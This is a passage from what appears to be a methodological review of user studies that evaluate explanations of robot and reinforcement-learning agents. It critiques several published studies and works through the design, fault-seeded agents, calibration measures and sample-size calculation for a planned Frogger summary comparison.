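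Twelve people guided a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed the movement it had learned and then asked, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues chose that feature themselves, so the explanation was always correct and the study didn't test the method for finding gaps. They then retrained the robot on each person's demonstrations and measured how well its new movements met all four objectives.

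The normalised score rose by 0.021 after explanations, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its movement (p < 0.001 for explanations against each alternative). However, in the explanation condition alone, the learning algorithm gave extra weight to the feature the robot had named, on the assumption that the person had attended to it. Without this weighting, the score after explanations fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

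The improvement therefore came from combining the explanation with an algorithm that used it. The explanation justifies the weighting, so the benefit to the whole system is legitimate, but it is weak evidence that people gave better demonstrations.

Participants' demonstrations did change. After an explanation, people mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, and they controlled the other features less consistently. After watching the robot's movement, they often concentrated on the wrong feature. Video summaries carry the same risk, since viewers can see a flawed movement and misdiagnose the flaw.

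The explanations could also be ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about its distance from the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved as far away as possible. Neither workload nor preference differed significantly between conditions. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred seeing the movement and two preferred no guidance. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed moderate differences.

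### Ratings and predictions in two studies

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) relied mainly on ratings. Its system draws a graph of how quantities in a strategy game, such as the number of units on each side, affect one another. Eight experienced players used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate the graphs for individual game positions. The averages were 4.63 for understanding, 4.50 for satisfaction and between 4.00 and 4.75 for three questions about trust. These ratings are high, but the players rated no alternative explanation for comparison.

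The players also predicted what would happen a few steps later. They got all eight answers right with the graphs, and four of eight when they saw earlier positions and SHAP values instead. If each player answered once under each condition, four did better with the graphs and none did worse. A split at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. For one published question, players had to say which of the agent's units an increase in the enemy's heavy units would affect first, which is close to reading an arrow off the graph. Zhang and colleagues describe their study as exploratory.

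In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) made prediction the main task. They trained a decision tree to imitate a Ms. Pac-Man agent, then gave 50 people the feature values for four game states. Participants traced a path through the tree to an action and rated their trust in the tree after all four questions.

These predictions have right answers, but Qian and colleagues scored them against the tree, not the original agent. A perfect score therefore shows that people can follow the tree's branches, not that they understand the agent, especially as the tree's features have labels such as "F13" with no stated meaning. For one moon-landing agent in the same paper, the tree chose the same action as the agent in 78 per cent of states, so someone who followed the tree perfectly would be wrong about the agent in the rest. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tree was easier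 to follow or more trusted than another explanation.

### A worked comparison of two rules

Suppose researchers want to make the missing comparison between state importance and Sequeira and Gervasio's elements. They compare HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with a summary of frequent and infrequent situations in Frogger. They train four agents. Two are sound, one can't see cars that enter from the left, and one jumps for logs that are moving too fast to catch.

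Because the researchers build in the faults, they know the correct answers and don't have to rely on their own impressions of the agents. They also include agents without faults so that people can't score well by assuming that every agent is faulty.

Both rules choose clips from the same recorded games. Every summary contains four five-second clips, and participants watch each summary twice in the same layout. Otherwise, one rule could win because it had better games to choose from or more screen time. Each rule produces ten summaries of each agent from separate batches of games, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky clip.

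Another group watches random clips, to show whether either rule for choosing clips is worth using. The Frogger study lacked this baseline. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a group with no explanation. If people in that group, who have read only the rules of Frogger, do as well as everyone else, the questions are measuring common sense.

After the clips, participants see 12 paused situations, three for each agent, and decide whether to take over or leave the agent in control. None of the situations appears in any clip, so remembering the clips isn't enough. Boggess and colleagues similarly used one map for the explanation and another for the prediction in some of their questions. The researchers determine the right answers by running the agent many times from each situation. Taking over is correct if the agent usually loses a life that a competent player would have saved.

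Half the test situations should call for the user to take over, and some should involve the built-in faults. The situations should be chosen without using either selection rule, because a test made up of states with high state importance, for example, would favour HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

Participants also give the probability that each of their decisions is right, from 50 to 100 per cent. This shows whether a summary makes people more accurate or only more certain. If average confidence is 85 per cent and accuracy is 65 per cent, people are overconfident by 20 percentage points. A rule that raised confidence without raising accuracy could do harm, even if participants liked it.

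Before collecting data, the researchers publish their planned sample size, their reasons for excluding participants and one main comparison, here the proportion of correct decisions under the two rules. This stops them from trying many analyses and reporting the most favourable. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The analysis also has to allow for repeated answers from the same person and about the same agent, summary and situation.

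#### One condition or several per person

The researchers must also decide whether each person sees one rule or both. If each person sees one, the approximate number of people needed per group is:

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\sigma^2+\dfrac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the difference the researchers want to detect, p is average accuracy, m is the number of questions per person, and σ is the standard deviation of people's underlying accuracy. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

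Suppose accuracy is 60 per cent with one rule and 70 per cent with the other, so p averages 0.65 and δ is 0.10. With 12 questions and σ = 0.15, each group needs about 66 people. If everyone instead sees both rules and answers 12 questions about each, stable differences in ability cancel out because each person's scores are compared with their own. σ then drops out of the formula, and the study needs only about 30 people in total. Both figures are minimums because they leave out variation between agents, summaries and situations.

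People who see every condition learn about Frogger, and perhaps about the agents' faults, from one set of clips, which can help them with the next. They may also guess which rule the researchers favour. Merker and colleagues assigned two people to each of the six possible orders of their three conditions. This spreads the effects of practice evenly, but it doesn't fully solve the problem if one condition teaches people more than another. Using different agents for each rule would help, provided the researchers rotate which agents go with which rule.

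Buçinca and colleagues combined the two designs in their decision-making experiment. Each person in the main group saw both kinds of explanation, while separate groups had either no explanation or no AI. For the Frogger comparison, it is safer to show each person only one rule, because the same four agents appear under every rule and people can't unlearn a fault once they have noticed it.
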